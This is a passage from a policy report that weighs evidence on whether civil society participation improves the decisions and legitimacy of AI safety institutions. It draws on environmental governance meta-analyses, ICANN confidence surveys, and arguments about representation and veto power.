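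The theorem also requires a true value. A safeguard has a real failure rate, but no measurement can establish how much failure the public should tolerate. A civil society member may have a strong claim to be heard on how much to tolerate too, but that claim would not rest on the member's answer cancelling out someone else's error.

An institute could detect this mechanism by asking members to write down their estimates before they talk, then comparing those estimates with later results. If members shared a bias, their estimates would keep falling on the same side of the truth. A useful outsider would bring the combined estimate closer to the truth. This method is practical for frequent events, such as a safeguard failing under attack, but not for a catastrophe that may never happen.

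### Making officials give reasons

Scrutiny can influence officials before a member says anything. An official who knows that a consumer group will read the draft and ask why the test left out children may add them or prepare a proper reason for leaving them out. Newig found the same idea in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. The convention treats openness partly as a way to control officials.

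Officials anticipate the questions, so the minutes may show little sign of the effect. Better evidence would be drafts that improve shortly before members see them, written replies to rejected advice, and decisions that officials withdraw when they can't defend them. Longer explanations alone don't show that decisions improved, since officials can also write at length in support of a bad one. The effect also depends on the rights that come with the seat, because a member who sees only the final report can embarrass officials but can't make them reconsider in time.

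### Acceptance and compliance

People may obey a decision more readily if they helped make it, because it reflects their interests or because they think the procedure was fair. Newig cites research suggesting that perceived fairness can have this effect even when the decision goes against them. The effect is likely to weaken if participants find that officials settled the important points elsewhere.

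According to Newig and colleagues, acceptance matters most where nobody can monitor and enforce a decision centrally. An institute that tests models by agreement with their developers is roughly in that position. But the developers are the ones who have to comply, and a rights group's approval won't make a company repair its model. Approval might help indirectly if customers or employees trusted the group and put pressure on the company. It could also lead the company to take the institute less seriously if the company regarded the group as hostile.

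Evidence for this mechanism would be developers carrying out more of an institute's recommendations, or doing so sooner, after civil society joined. Fewer lawsuits against the institute would also count, but a survey showing that the public approved of the new members would not.

### Delay and weak agreements

Every extra person who must approve a decision can slow it down or stop it. Early researchers on how governments carry out policy called each required approval a "clearance point", and Newig notes that they saw participation as an obstacle for this reason. If a proposal needs ten separate approvals and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten.

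Delay is especially harmful when a company can release its model without waiting for the institute's report. Signs of delay would include longer gaps between draft and publication, and more reports that appear after release. An evaluator would also have to check who caused the delay. For instance, the Commission was slow to appoint the Advisory Forum, which harmed participation but wasn't caused by it.

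A group can also reach agreement by weakening its decision. A veto player is someone whose consent a decision requires. Newig and colleagues explain that as the number of veto players grows, a group becomes more likely to settle on the least that everyone will accept, particularly if its members start with very different positions. A member with only an advisory seat can't have this effect, because the body can go ahead without their consent.

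A council might need unanimity to set a deadline for reporting safety incidents. Its company members will accept nothing shorter than 30 days, and a consumer group that wants a one-day deadline then joins. If the group prefers a 30-day rule to none, the deadline is still 30 days, and if it refuses, there is no rule. Its veto can produce the one-day deadline only if the companies would rather accept that than have no rule.

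The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members disagree. Each new veto makes a warning less likely if everyone must agree before an institute calls a model dangerous, but makes the institute more cautious if everyone must agree before it calls a model safe. Comparing successive drafts would show whether members had reached agreement by weakening the text, such as by replacing numbers and deadlines with phrases like "where appropriate".

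### Leaks and withheld information

A leak could expose a company's trade secrets or help an attacker, so a body that holds such information has good reason to worry about who receives it. Even without a leak, a company that suspects a campaign group will publish what it learns may give the institute less access to its model, which makes everyone's tests worse. NIST's limits on what its consortium members can say reduce this fear, but they also put campaign groups at a disadvantage.

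Officials can also protect information by moving the real discussion to meetings that exclude outside groups. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), which argues for wider participation, describes how the Council of Europe negotiated its treaty on AI. Outside groups could submit written comments and attend plenary sessions, but governments negotiated the text without them. Global Partners Digital doesn't attribute this to a fear of leaks, and governments have other reasons for bargaining in private.

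Signs of withheld information would include less detailed papers, shorter access to models after the new members arrived, and formal meetings that merely approved what a smaller group had already decided. A leak would be easier to spot but could be hard to trace, since company and government staff can leak too.

### Co-optation

Co-optation means bringing critics or rivals into an organisation to reduce the threat they pose. Unlike capture, it targets the critics rather than the institution. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the concept in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency that built dams and supplied electricity. He distinguished between giving outsiders the appearance of authority and giving them a real share of power. The agency made real concessions to powerful local farming interests, and its policies changed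 as a result. Co-optation can therefore change the organisation as well as the outsiders, but a weak group is more likely to get only the appearance of authority.

This can happen without anyone bribing or threatening a critic. Newig and colleagues describe how friendly relations encourage environmental groups to make concessions, while the expectation that everyone will be "reasonable" makes anger look unhelpful. Groups may also give up lawsuits and protests, which sometimes work better than talking. The survey by Tallberg and colleagues may reflect similar pressure. In the three regional organisations, NGOs that relied more on mobilising the public tended to report less influence. The researchers thought these groups were probably turning to the public because officials wouldn't listen, but officials may also prefer quieter groups. A French representative told the researchers that an NGO's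 message "has to be calibrated" to fit the diplomatic process.

Newig and colleagues list trust among the conditions that help people learn from one another and among those that make co-optation more likely. Clear rules and a professional facilitator can reduce the risk of co-optation. A civil society group could also keep its independence by retaining the right to publish a dissent and by leaving lawsuits to an allied organisation that has no seat.

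If a group softens its criticism after joining an institute, that can be a sign of co-optation, but the group may instead have won a concession or discovered that its earlier fears were wrong. Co-optation is the better explanation if the institute's conduct hasn't changed, the group can point to no new evidence, and similar groups outside are still complaining. It is even more likely if the institute advertises the group's membership whenever others criticise the institute.

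### Civil society has biases too

Adding civil society members may only replace one problem with another if they distort decisions in their own favour. A campaign against dangerous AI raises money more easily when people are frightened. A union wants to protect its members' jobs, sometimes at the expense of people who would benefit from a new product. Tallberg and colleagues assume that NGOs act strategically, much like other interest groups, and that officials can't fully screen out their bias.

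In the invented panel, an outsider who correctly says 6 per cent raises the mean only to 3.2. To bring the mean up to 6, the outsider would have to say 20. Averaging therefore rewards exaggeration, and the companies' representatives could respond by giving estimates that are too low.

Some theorists expect discussion to filter out bad contributions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that one more uninformed voice can at most delay a group's conclusion. Romaniega replied that Landemore had assumed the filter works. In Romaniega's mathematical model, a diverse group can get stuck on a poor answer because a single member makes one mistake and the group stops when its members disagree. That model also depends heavily on its assumptions, because it compares the diverse group with a group of able members that can never make an answer worse and always includes someone who can improve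 it. Neither argument can establish how a real committee would behave.

A civil society member can be biased and still be useful. Company and government staff have their own interests, so excluding civil society leaves their biases with less opposition. A member with the opposite bias can expose a mistake that everyone else had a reason to overlook.

But opposite biases cancel out exactly only by luck, and a panel that is already accurate will become less accurate if it gives weight to an exaggerated estimate. An institute can reduce the risk by asking for the evidence behind each estimate, requiring every member to disclose their funding, and appointing several groups with different interests. It can also keep a record of everyone's past estimates, including its own staff's, and give less weight to people who are repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

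## Where participation has been measured, did decisions improve?

AI safety institutions are too new, and publish too little, for researchers to compare hundreds of their decisions. But environmental agencies have involved outside groups for decades, and researchers have documented more than 2,000 cases. On average, environmental decisions were stronger when participants had real influence over them. The evidence that including more groups helps is much weaker, and hardly any studies have shown that participation left a river or forest in better condition.

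### How researchers scored 305 decisions

The best evidence is a 2023 meta-analysis by Jens Newig and his co-authors. It covers 305 public decisions in 22 Western democracies, on matters such as land use, wildlife, fresh water and sites for waste plants. An article by the same team, led by Nicolas Jager, explains how they built their database. It is reprinted in Kochskämper's *Understanding Learning in Water Governance* (2021).

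The researchers searched for case studies published up to 2014 in English, German, French or Spanish. They kept 639 cases with enough detail and randomly selected 305 of them. In some cases officials negotiated the decision with outside groups, and in others they decided more or less alone, so the database can be used to compare decisions made with more and less participation.

Three trained readers separately scored every case on more than 250 variables, mostly from 0 to 4. They also rated the quality of the information behind each score, and the researchers gave better-informed scores more weight. The readers met to correct mistakes but didn't have to agree. Their scores were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.79 out of 1.

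The readers scored participation on three dimensions. Communication is how much information and discussion passed between the organisers and the participants. Representation is how closely the participants matched the range of interests among the public. Power delegation is how far the process's design let participants "develop and determine the output".

The output is the final document, such as a plan, agreement or permit. The readers first agreed on what would have happened if existing trends had continued. They then scored the document's environmental standard from −4, close to the worst possible result, to 4, close to the best achievable with the knowledge of the time. A river plan that did not change existing trends would score 0, even if the river was already getting cleaner. The average score was 0.85, a modest improvement.

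### Power mattered more than presence

The 2023 analysis used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. All three dimensions of participation affected the environmental standard of decisions, and power delegation was the most stable predictor. More intensive communication predicted stronger conservation of nature but not stronger protection of human health from environmental hazards. Participants' own environmental views also mattered a great deal, though how much varied with context.

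Two related analyses of the same database indicate the size of these effects. In the article that Kochskämper reprinted, power delegation had a direct effect of 0.32, meaning that when delegation rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), the environmental standard rose by 0.32 of a standard deviation. In the original units, two extra points on the 0-to-4 delegation scale were associated with a decision about 0.8 points better, nearly as much as the average decision improved on existing trends.

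Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, found a smaller effect of 0.21, or about half a point for the same change in delegation. Their estimate accounts for trust, conflict and participants' willingness to cooperate, among other influences.

| | Jager's article (204 cases, no control variables) | 2019 study of learning (276 cases, with controls) |
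|---|---|---|
| **Power delegation** | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| **Communication** | 0.10, indirect | 0.07, not statistically significant |
| **Representation** | 0.04, indirect, not statistically significant | −0.10, not statistically significant |

In these cases, participants generally had the most power in negotiations, round tables, working groups and steering groups, less in advisory groups, and little in public hearings. The EU's Advisory Forum resembles an advisory group, so the findings are mildly encouraging for its members, but less so for people who send comments to CAISSI.

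An earlier analysis, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* (Jager, Challies and colleagues, 2019), found that better representation of civil society had no significant effect on conservation. Stronger representation of groups that wanted to exploit natural resources made decisions significantly worse for conservation. If AI bodies work similarly, limiting the influence of companies could matter more than adding seats for their critics.

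Newig and colleagues also used the database to test whether outsiders improve decisions by bringing new information. They measured whether each decision had used local knowledge or an idea nobody had discussed before. Decisions that used either tended to be better for the environment, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for how the process worked and how far participants trusted one another, a result they described as "against all expectations". Kochskämper examined eight cases of water planning in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found that participants learned a good deal but that their learning hardly affected the results.

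This is a problem for advocates of civil society seats in AI, who often argue that local knowledge is valuable. An average can still hide cases in which a charity tells officials something vital. But an institute that collects such knowledge and gives the people who provide it no power over the decision shouldn't expect its decisions to improve much.

### Did participation cause the improvement?

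An agency that cares about the environment may also be more willing to share power. Its decisions would then be both greener and more participatory, even if participation did nothing to make them greener. To try to rule this out, the 2023 analysis controlled for the agencies' goals, comparing agencies with similar intentions.

In the earlier analysis by Jager and colleagues, most of the strong correlations between participation and environmental standards "largely disappear" after controlling for the agency's goals. The correlations remained for power delegation and for deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons instead of just stating positions. The results published in 2023 were more favorable to communication and representation. Delegation deserves the most confidence because it is the only feature of participation that held up in every version.

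Even this result could be partly due to agencies sharing power more readily when the problem is easy or the opposing sides already nearly agree. The readers also took the agency's goals, the participants' power and the quality of the decision from the same case studies, so an author who admired a process might have described all three too generously. Newig and colleagues acknowledged this "halo effect" but doubted that it had distorted their results much, because most case-study authors had assessed the text of the agreements for themselves.

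The choice of cases may also have biased the results. Scholars are more likely to write about a dramatic success or failure than about a committee that changed nothing, and more than two-thirds of the cases the team found lacked enough detail to use. The team had included theses and official reports, hoping to find more failures. Data-entry errors matter much less. In a corrigendum to *Pathways to Implementation*, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2021) reported that they had entered two cases twice, which is why some of the team's papers refer to 307 cases. Removing the duplicates changed the effects in the article's main model by at most 0.04.

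A bigger limitation is that the scores describe documents, and even a strict plan doesn't help a river unless someone carries it out. Jager's article also looked at implementation, but its model explained only 8 per cent of the variation between cases. Stakeholders' acceptance of a decision made implementation somewhat more likely, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that giving participants more power increased acceptance.

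Some of the benefit may also be lost before a decision becomes binding. In *From Participation to Policy-Making*, Challies, Newig and colleagues report preliminary results from the same database. Binding political decisions tended to be slightly worse for the environment than the participants' proposals behind them. Politicians were less likely to adopt proposals in disputes where local residents opposed a project that would benefit the wider public. An AI company could likewise accept a testing panel's cheaper recommendations and ignore the one that would delay a release.

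### Better, or just greener?

The readers scored how well each decision protected the environment, not how pleased the participants were with it. This is sensible, but it doesn't completely separate quality from preference. The participants' environmental views strongly predicted the result, so a panel of conservationists with real power would probably write a greener plan than a panel of property developers. The higher score would show that the conservationists had got their way, but not whether the plan was worth any jobs or housing lost.

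For some purposes this doesn't matter, since an environmental agency exists to protect the environment. But an equivalent scale for AI would be harder to build. If safety campaigners gained power over a testing institute, they might well add stricter tests, and a reader who equated strictness with safety would count that as an improvement. Yet the extra tests might find nothing and could take up staff time that the institute needed for a more serious risk.

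Civil society groups also want different things from AI policy. A privacy group may object to the user monitoring that a campaign against biological weapons demands, and both could reasonably call their own proposal safer. Anyone repeating the environmental study for AI would first need to decide which harms to count and how to weigh them.

### American cases and direct comparisons

Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, used a broader definition of quality to examine 239 American cases of public participation since 1970. The criteria included whether a decision was cost-effective, whether it left some participants better off and none worse off, and whether participants had contributed information, analysis or new ideas. Of the 172 cases with enough information for an overall score, 117 scored high, 24 medium and 31 low.

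More demanding forms of participation did better. About half of the public meetings scored high, compared with 63 per cent of advisory committees that didn't seek consensus, 69 per cent of those that did, and 81 per cent of negotiations and mediations. The European-led research shows the same broad pattern, although negotiations also tend to attract more money and more committed participants.

Two of Beierle's cases show the difference. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept tight control of the agenda and informed residents mainly through public meetings. The residents had little technical help and contributed little to the clean-up plan. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, the Department of Energy set up a citizens' committee that worked for two years and hired its own consultants. The committee decided on future uses of the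 site, acceptable levels of risk and where the waste should go. The department credited it with a plan that saved taxpayers more than $2 billion.

Beierle's figures need more caution than Newig's. All 239 cases involved the public, so the study can't show how agencies would have done alone. Readers mostly judged "improvement" against an alternative that participants or authors had in mind. For 69 of the 172 cases, the score was based only on what participants had contributed, on the assumption that some public input was better than none, which a critic of participation would dispute. Beierle did, however, check whether authors with a possible reason to exaggerate success had inflated the results. Among cases with a possible bias, 73 per cent scored high, against 68 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

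Beierle and Jerry Cayford later applied a broader measure of success to the 239 cases. According to *The Effects of Public Participation*, a National Academies review of the American evidence, fewer than a quarter of public meetings and hearings were highly successful on this measure, compared with more than 90 per cent of negotiations and mediations. But the negotiators sometimes reached agreement by "leaving out participants or ignoring issues". Excluding the most difficult critics can therefore make a committee look very successful to its remaining members.

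Some studies compare similar decisions directly. The political scientist Laura Langbein questioned 152 participants in 14 EPA rule-makings. The agency had negotiated eight of the rules with interested groups and used its ordinary procedure for the other six. Participants in the negotiations gave higher ratings on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But people challenged the negotiated rules in court just as often.

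Another group of studies compared 20 American estuaries in a federal programme for participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme thought their policies were more effective, but they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on the more difficult estuaries, which would make the comparison unfair. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat participants' opinions as proof of results. The NGO survey by Tallberg and colleagues has a similar limitation because it relied on the groups' own ratings.

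The closest environmental equivalent of an AI testing institute may be a scientific panel that assesses a global problem such as climate change or ozone depletion. Ronald Mitchell and colleagues studied a range of these assessments, many of which involved only scientists. According to the National Academies, Mitchell's team found that assessments with more stakeholder participation were perceived as having more influence on policy, partly because policymakers found them more relevant. The scientists sometimes had to choose between relevance and credibility, for instance when policymakers wanted answers that went beyond the evidence. An AI institute with civil society members might therefore ask more useful questions, but it would still need to let its scientists say when they didn't know the answer.

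### Voting seats at the Global Fund

None of these studies tests the strongest kind of seat, a permanent vote on the board of a large institution. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria reserves three of its board's 20 voting seats for civil society: one for NGOs in developed countries, one for NGOs in developing countries, and one for communities affected by the diseases.

The voting rules give these three members power out of proportion to their number. They and seven representatives of developing countries form one voting group of ten, and donor governments, companies and private foundations form the other. When the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. If everyone votes, four members of either group can block a proposal, so the civil society members need the support of only one of those seven representatives to block it.

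The Global Fund shows that a major international body can give civil society real votes and keep working. It is much harder to tell whether those votes saved lives, because the Fund also spends billions of dollars on medicines, tests and mosquito nets, and there is no equivalent fund without civil society votes to compare it with. The best available approach would be to track particular proposals and see what changed after civil society members objected.

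### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is to consider what powers a seat carries before considering how many seats there are. ECNL objected to the small share of non-profits on the EU's Advisory Forum, but judging by the environmental evidence, the Forum's limited power to raise subjects on its own initiative may be a greater weakness. A testing institute could apply this lesson by letting outside members choose some of its tests, even if its own staff ran them and kept the results confidential.

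The type of risk may also matter. *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems? (2025)* analysed 303 decisions and found that intensive deliberation was key to addressing long-term problems, such as nuclear waste, while the representation of environmental and economic interests made no difference. The reverse was true for short-term problems. AI safety institutions deal with both kinds, since criminals already use AI for fraud, while the loss of human control over AI is mostly a future concern. Balanced representation might help more with fraud, and intensive deliberation more with loss of control, though nobody has tested this in AI.

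In-depth discussion requires more than occasional meetings. The National Academies describe a study of citizens' boards at eight contaminated sites run by the Department of Energy. The two most successful boards met for two days every other month and had both executive and technical committees. Two boards with neither the committees nor the long meetings ranked at or near the bottom. The EU's Forum is required to meet only twice a year, so most of its in-depth discussion will probably have to happen in sub-groups.

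However, a process may not have to last for years, since Newig and colleagues found no significant link between its length and the environmental standard of the decision. This is fairly encouraging for institutes that may have only weeks to test a model, although few environmental decisions are made that quickly.

Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to AI. More than 80 per cent of Beierle's cases concerned a single site or natural feature, where residents could know things about the land that officials didn't. An AI model has users all over the world, and no group has comparable knowledge of them all. Environmental agencies can also often write a decision into a permit that a company must obey. Britain's AI Security Institute can't, so a better decision about what to test might not change what a company releases.

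The environmental participants were also better equipped than many civil society groups would be at an AI institute. In about 40 per cent of Beierle's cases with data on participants' skills, most participants had significant technical skills, and in another 45 per cent at least some did. In two-thirds of cases, they could get technical information and advice that they considered good. To create similar conditions, an AI institute would have to give its civil society members expert help and access to test results, some of which are secret. Otherwise, they could end up like the residents at Lipari, who attended the meetings but had almost no influence on the plan.

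Newig's team also studied only Western democracies, because they expected participation to work differently in other political systems. Their results can't show what would happen if a group from Kenya or India took a seat on an international AI body, or how much power the group would need to change a decision.

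## Does participation make an institution more legitimate?

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they have in an institution. Most such surveys cover intergovernmental bodies such as the UN. ICANN is a closer comparison for civil society seats because civil society takes part in its policy-making alongside companies, engineers, academics and governments.

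### Who trusts ICANN?

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) reports two surveys. In 2018 and 2019, the research team interviewed 467 ICANN insiders and 62 "informed outsiders", who worked on internet governance but took no part in ICANN. Respondents rated their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence (0–4) |
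|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| Board members | 30 | 3.00 |
| Participants from stakeholder groups | 305 | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 2.18 |

Staff and board members had high confidence, while participants' confidence was about halfway between moderate and high. Among the participants and board members, academics were the most confident, at 2.79. Civil society tied with businesses outside the domain name industry for the lowest score, 2.39. But the differences between sectors were small enough to be due to chance.

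In the other survey, Jongen, Scholte and colleagues questioned 860 leaders in government, party politics, business, the media, research and civil society, drawn from six countries and from international organisations. Their average confidence in ICANN was 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which put it fifth among 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank. Civil society leaders were again the least confident, at 1.47. About half of the leaders gave no opinion of ICANN, and the researchers didn't survey the general public because so few people have heard of it. Two decades of open participation had given ICANN a fairly good reputation among a small number of people.

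These figures measure levels of belief and don't show that participation caused anyone to trust ICANN. People who dislike ICANN can stop attending, which removes them from the average. Of the participants the researchers invited, 59 per cent gave no interview, and they may have felt differently from those who did. There is also no version of ICANN without stakeholder groups to compare it with. Jongen and Scholte call their analysis descriptive, not causal.

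In their figures, ICANN's insiders had more confidence in ICANN (2.54) than in the Internet Governance Forum (2.02). The informed outsiders, whom the researchers had found among the Forum's regular participants, had more confidence in the Forum (2.52) than in ICANN (2.18). Taking part may have raised each group's confidence in the body it attended, or people may have joined the body they already preferred.

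Government participants were slightly more confident in ICANN than business participants, even though companies have a strong position in it and governments a secondary one.

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2023) then looked at which features of ICANN were associated with confidence in it among the same 467 insiders. Many features were, but not all, and people's personal and social circumstances mattered too. In a conference paper on this work, they reported that confidence tended to be higher among people satisfied with ICANN's purpose, procedures and effectiveness. They did not list democratic or fair outcomes among the features linked to confidence. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since someone who already likes ICANN will probably think well of its procedures.

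Good design doesn't guarantee confidence. In *Empowering the Global South?*, Jongen, Scholte and colleagues (2026) interviewed 391 people involved in three regional bodies that hand out internet addresses. All three have seven-member boards elected by their members and let other interested people join policy discussions without a vote. The Asia-Pacific and Latin American bodies inspired some of the highest confidence of any internet governance bodies, but opinions of the African one were sharply divided, which the researchers linked to problems in how it operated.

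### Experiments on public trust

Survey experiments provide better evidence of causation. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information about an institution and compare their answers. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports such an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States.

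A control group rated its confidence, from 0 to 10, in the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The other participants first read a short positive statement about the organisation, such as that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public". Each of six groups read about a different quality, and all six qualities raised confidence.

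| Quality described in the statement | Increase in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

The increases are modest. Even the largest is only about as big as the gap in the control group between the UN's security work and the IMF. The researchers think the effects would be larger in real life, where people hear such messages repeatedly. The results also varied by subject, and none of the statements about climate work had a statistically significant effect.

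Advocates of civil society seats should be careful with this study, because civil society involvement was not one of the six qualities. The statement about democratic procedure concerned transparency. If the result carries over to AI, an institute could gain some public trust by publishing more of its work, without appointing civil society members.

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran three experiments about international climate talks to test the effect of involvement itself. They recruited people from several countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Gampfer has summarised the experiments.

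In one study, people chose a five-member delegation to represent their country at talks. Most picked a fairly even mix of officials and civil society representatives, who could come from scientific institutions and business associations as well. Telling people beforehand that the talks should be representative, or that they should be effective, made no difference to their choices, so they seemed to want civil society there without having a particular reason.

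In another experiment, some people saw a delegation made up only of officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Both groups gave nearly the same ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be. People somewhat distrusted the business representative but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about equally.

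In the third experiment, people who had rated the mixed delegation learned that only officials would attend from the following year, and their ratings fell sharply. Ratings rose substantially when others learned that civil society would join a delegation of officials.

The experiment with a change may exaggerate the effect, because people rated the institution twice with only one new fact in between and could easily guess which fact was supposed to matter. In the experiment without a change, each person saw only one delegation and had nothing to compare it with. Real life may resemble either experiment. Trust in an institute might rise when it announces new civil society members, then fade once people get used to them, while an institute that removes such members could face a backlash.

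Scholars sometimes cite this research for a simpler conclusion. For instance, *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito, 2016) cites it as evidence that civil society involvement increases public support. It also reports an estimate that 56 per cent of international organisations gave some access to outside groups or companies in 1990, and more than 90 per cent in 2010. Now that access is so common, a new AI body that admits no outsiders might look as though it has shut people out.

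The public may also care more about a body's membership when it has real power. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes a study of what citizens want from commissions that make public decisions. They cared most about performance, then about involvement and transparency. But they cared more about a commission's composition when it could carry out its decisions without further approval from local governments. By that logic, people would care more about who sits on a body that can block an AI model than on one that only gives advice.

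### What the participants themselves think

Civil society groups with access to an institution know more about it than the public does, but access alone doesn't seem to make them see it as more legitimate. In *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) surveyed organisations with varying levels of involvement in international bodies and concluded that involvement was "unproductive" for democratic legitimacy in the organisations' own view.

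*The stakeholder model paradox* (Hanegraaff and Poletti, 2017) reports a survey of 300 randomly selected organisations, covering four bodies: the UN, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Council of Europe. More opportunities to participate were not associated with a better opinion of a body's democratic legitimacy. Opinions were better among organisations that felt they had influenced the body's policies and among those from more democratic countries.

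Because this was a survey, it can't establish what caused these opinions. A group that gets its way has an obvious reason to call the process democratic. Close contact may also reveal faults that cancel out any goodwill. Still, the result fits the environmental research, in which decisions improved most reliably when participants had power over them. It is harder to reconcile with the ICANN survey, where the more powerful sectors weren't more confident. The difference may be because groups judge a body by whether their own proposals succeeded rather than by their sector's formal position.

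Hanegraaff and Poletti suggested another reason why access might achieve less than hoped. They classified 8,624 organisations active at UN climate conferences and World Trade Organization meetings between 1995 and 2012 by whether they represented national or transnational interests. As politics became more global, the share defending national interests grew. Opening a global institution to outside groups may therefore bring in more of the national bargaining that governments already do. But greater access partly offset the shift towards national interests, especially by drawing in transnational civic groups.

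### Should those affected have a say?

Normative legitimacy depends on moral argument, not on surveys. The main argument for civil society seats is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Applied to an AI safety institution, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The institution's decisions significantly affect people outside it.
2. People should have a meaningful say in decisions that significantly affect them.
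3. Elections and other existing channels don't give all of these people such a say.
4. Civil society groups can speak for people who can't take part themselves.
5. Civil society groups should therefore have seats.

The claim that an institution's decisions affect outsiders is easy to defend for some bodies. If a testing institute decides not to check a chatbot's medical advice, patients may suffer harm that a test would have prevented. The claim is weaker for a body whose advice developers usually ignore.

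The principle that affected people should have a say is contentious. Being affected can give someone a right to be heard without giving them a share in the decision. For example, a verdict affects the defendant more than anyone, but few would argue that the defendant should sit on the jury. Courts instead offer defendants a hearing, reasons and an appeal.

The principle also covers groups that campaigners may not have in mind, such as AI companies. A failed safety test can cost a company a lot of money, so the company could demand a seat on the same grounds as a patients' group. Defenders of the principle could reasonably reply that a risk of injury deserves more weight than a risk to profits, but then someone has to rank interests before handing out seats, and people will disagree about the ranking.

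Whether existing channels are good enough depends on who is affected. British voters elect the government that runs the AI Security Institute, so they have an indirect say in its work, though hardly anyone votes based on how it plans its tests. A nurse in Kenya whose hospital uses a model tested in London has no vote in Britain. The argument for participation is strongest for company-run bodies, which answer to no electorate.

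Even if all four premises are true, they support a meaningful say, and a seat is only one way to provide it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that institutions the public already recognises should make the important rules for AI and explain them in terms people understand, and that people should be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. An institute could do all of this without civil society members. However, a right of appeal comes after a decision and is of little use to people who never learn which dangers an institute chose not to test for.

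### "Nobody elected them"

The most common objection disputes civil society groups' claim to speak for others. Bernauer and Betzold's *Civil society in global environmental governance* (2012) observes that many NGOs themselves lack democratic legitimacy. Voters can remove a minister but not the director of a campaign group. Giving the group a seat also gives its donors and supporters a second route to influence that other citizens don't have. Democracy Without Borders' *The UN's stakeholder approach is dangerous for democracy* complains that "stakeholder" has begun to displace "citizens" in UN circles. Citizens have equal votes by right, whereas somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

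One reply is that critics apply this standard unevenly. CircleID's *Open Ends Civil Society and Internet Governance Part I* reports that ICANN's other stakeholders had individual users removed from its board for being unrepresentative, although the governments and companies weren't representative either. That was unfair, but the unfairness doesn't make the users representative, and it could equally be a reason to demand better credentials from everyone.

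Another reply is that judges and scientific advisers are unelected too. They get their authority from laws passed by elected legislatures, and a civil society member can get it the same way. CircleID's *The Missing Constitutional Question in Multistakeholder Internet Governance* distinguishes a mandate that a community has conferred from one that somebody merely claims. Members of the EU's Advisory Forum have a conferred mandate to give advice, because the AI Act created the Forum and the Commission appointed them. That mandate doesn't entitle a consumer group on the Forum to speak for all consumers. A union with elected leaders can speak for its members about their working conditions, but it has no special authority on biological weapons.

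A charity that reports how abusers use AI agents may be right whether or not it represents anyone. This is a good reason to listen to the charity, but the case for giving it a seat then depends on whether that would improve decisions, not on democratic rights. In the environmental studies, new information alone did little to improve decisions.

The objection that civil society members are unelected becomes more serious as their seats become more powerful. People rarely need to be elected to give advice, but a member who can veto a safety standard exercises public power and should be able to explain where that power came from. This is a problem for reformers because the evidence favours seats with real power.

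There are partial solutions. An institute could let membership organisations elect their own representatives, or choose ordinary citizens by lot. It could also give civil society members power over part of the agenda but not over final decisions. Elections would still favour people who belong to organisations, and citizens chosen by lot would need a lot of technical help.

Company-run bodies have a further problem that civil society members can't fix. Abiri discusses the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. Independent directors might likewise make the procedures of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI fairer, but the companies' right to set the standards would still need some other basis, such as a law or public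 supervision.

### Does legitimacy make an institution more effective?

People who trust an institution may be more willing to fund it, share information with it and follow its recommendations. In the ICANN survey, 97 per cent of respondents called legitimacy quite or extremely important for ICANN. They typically predicted that without legitimacy, people would stop taking part and other institutions would take over. The respondents know ICANN well, but their opinions aren't evidence that legitimacy has had those effects.

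The effect of a civil society seat on an AI institute's work depends partly on whose trust it increases. A rights group on the board might reassure the legislators who set the institute's budget and powers, but make developers more guarded. The institute could then get worse access to models right away, while the new laws or funding that would make it more effective would come slowly.

The evidence that effectiveness leads to legitimacy is at least as good as the evidence for the reverse. Hanegraaff and Poletti describe a study by Dellmuth and Tallberg of public confidence in the UN in 26 countries between 1999 and 2004. Confidence depended strongly on the UN's capacity to deliver and on people's general trust in political institutions. There was only weak evidence that it depended on how the UN represented popular interests. An AI institute might therefore gain more trust by getting a dangerous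 flaw fixed than by giving civil society a seat, provided the public heard about the flaw.

Good performance doesn't always win acceptance, though. Abiri points to social media platforms, which gave people many new ways to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust over who had the right to set their rules. An institute with an excellent technical record could face a similar dispute if it started deciding which risks the public must accept.

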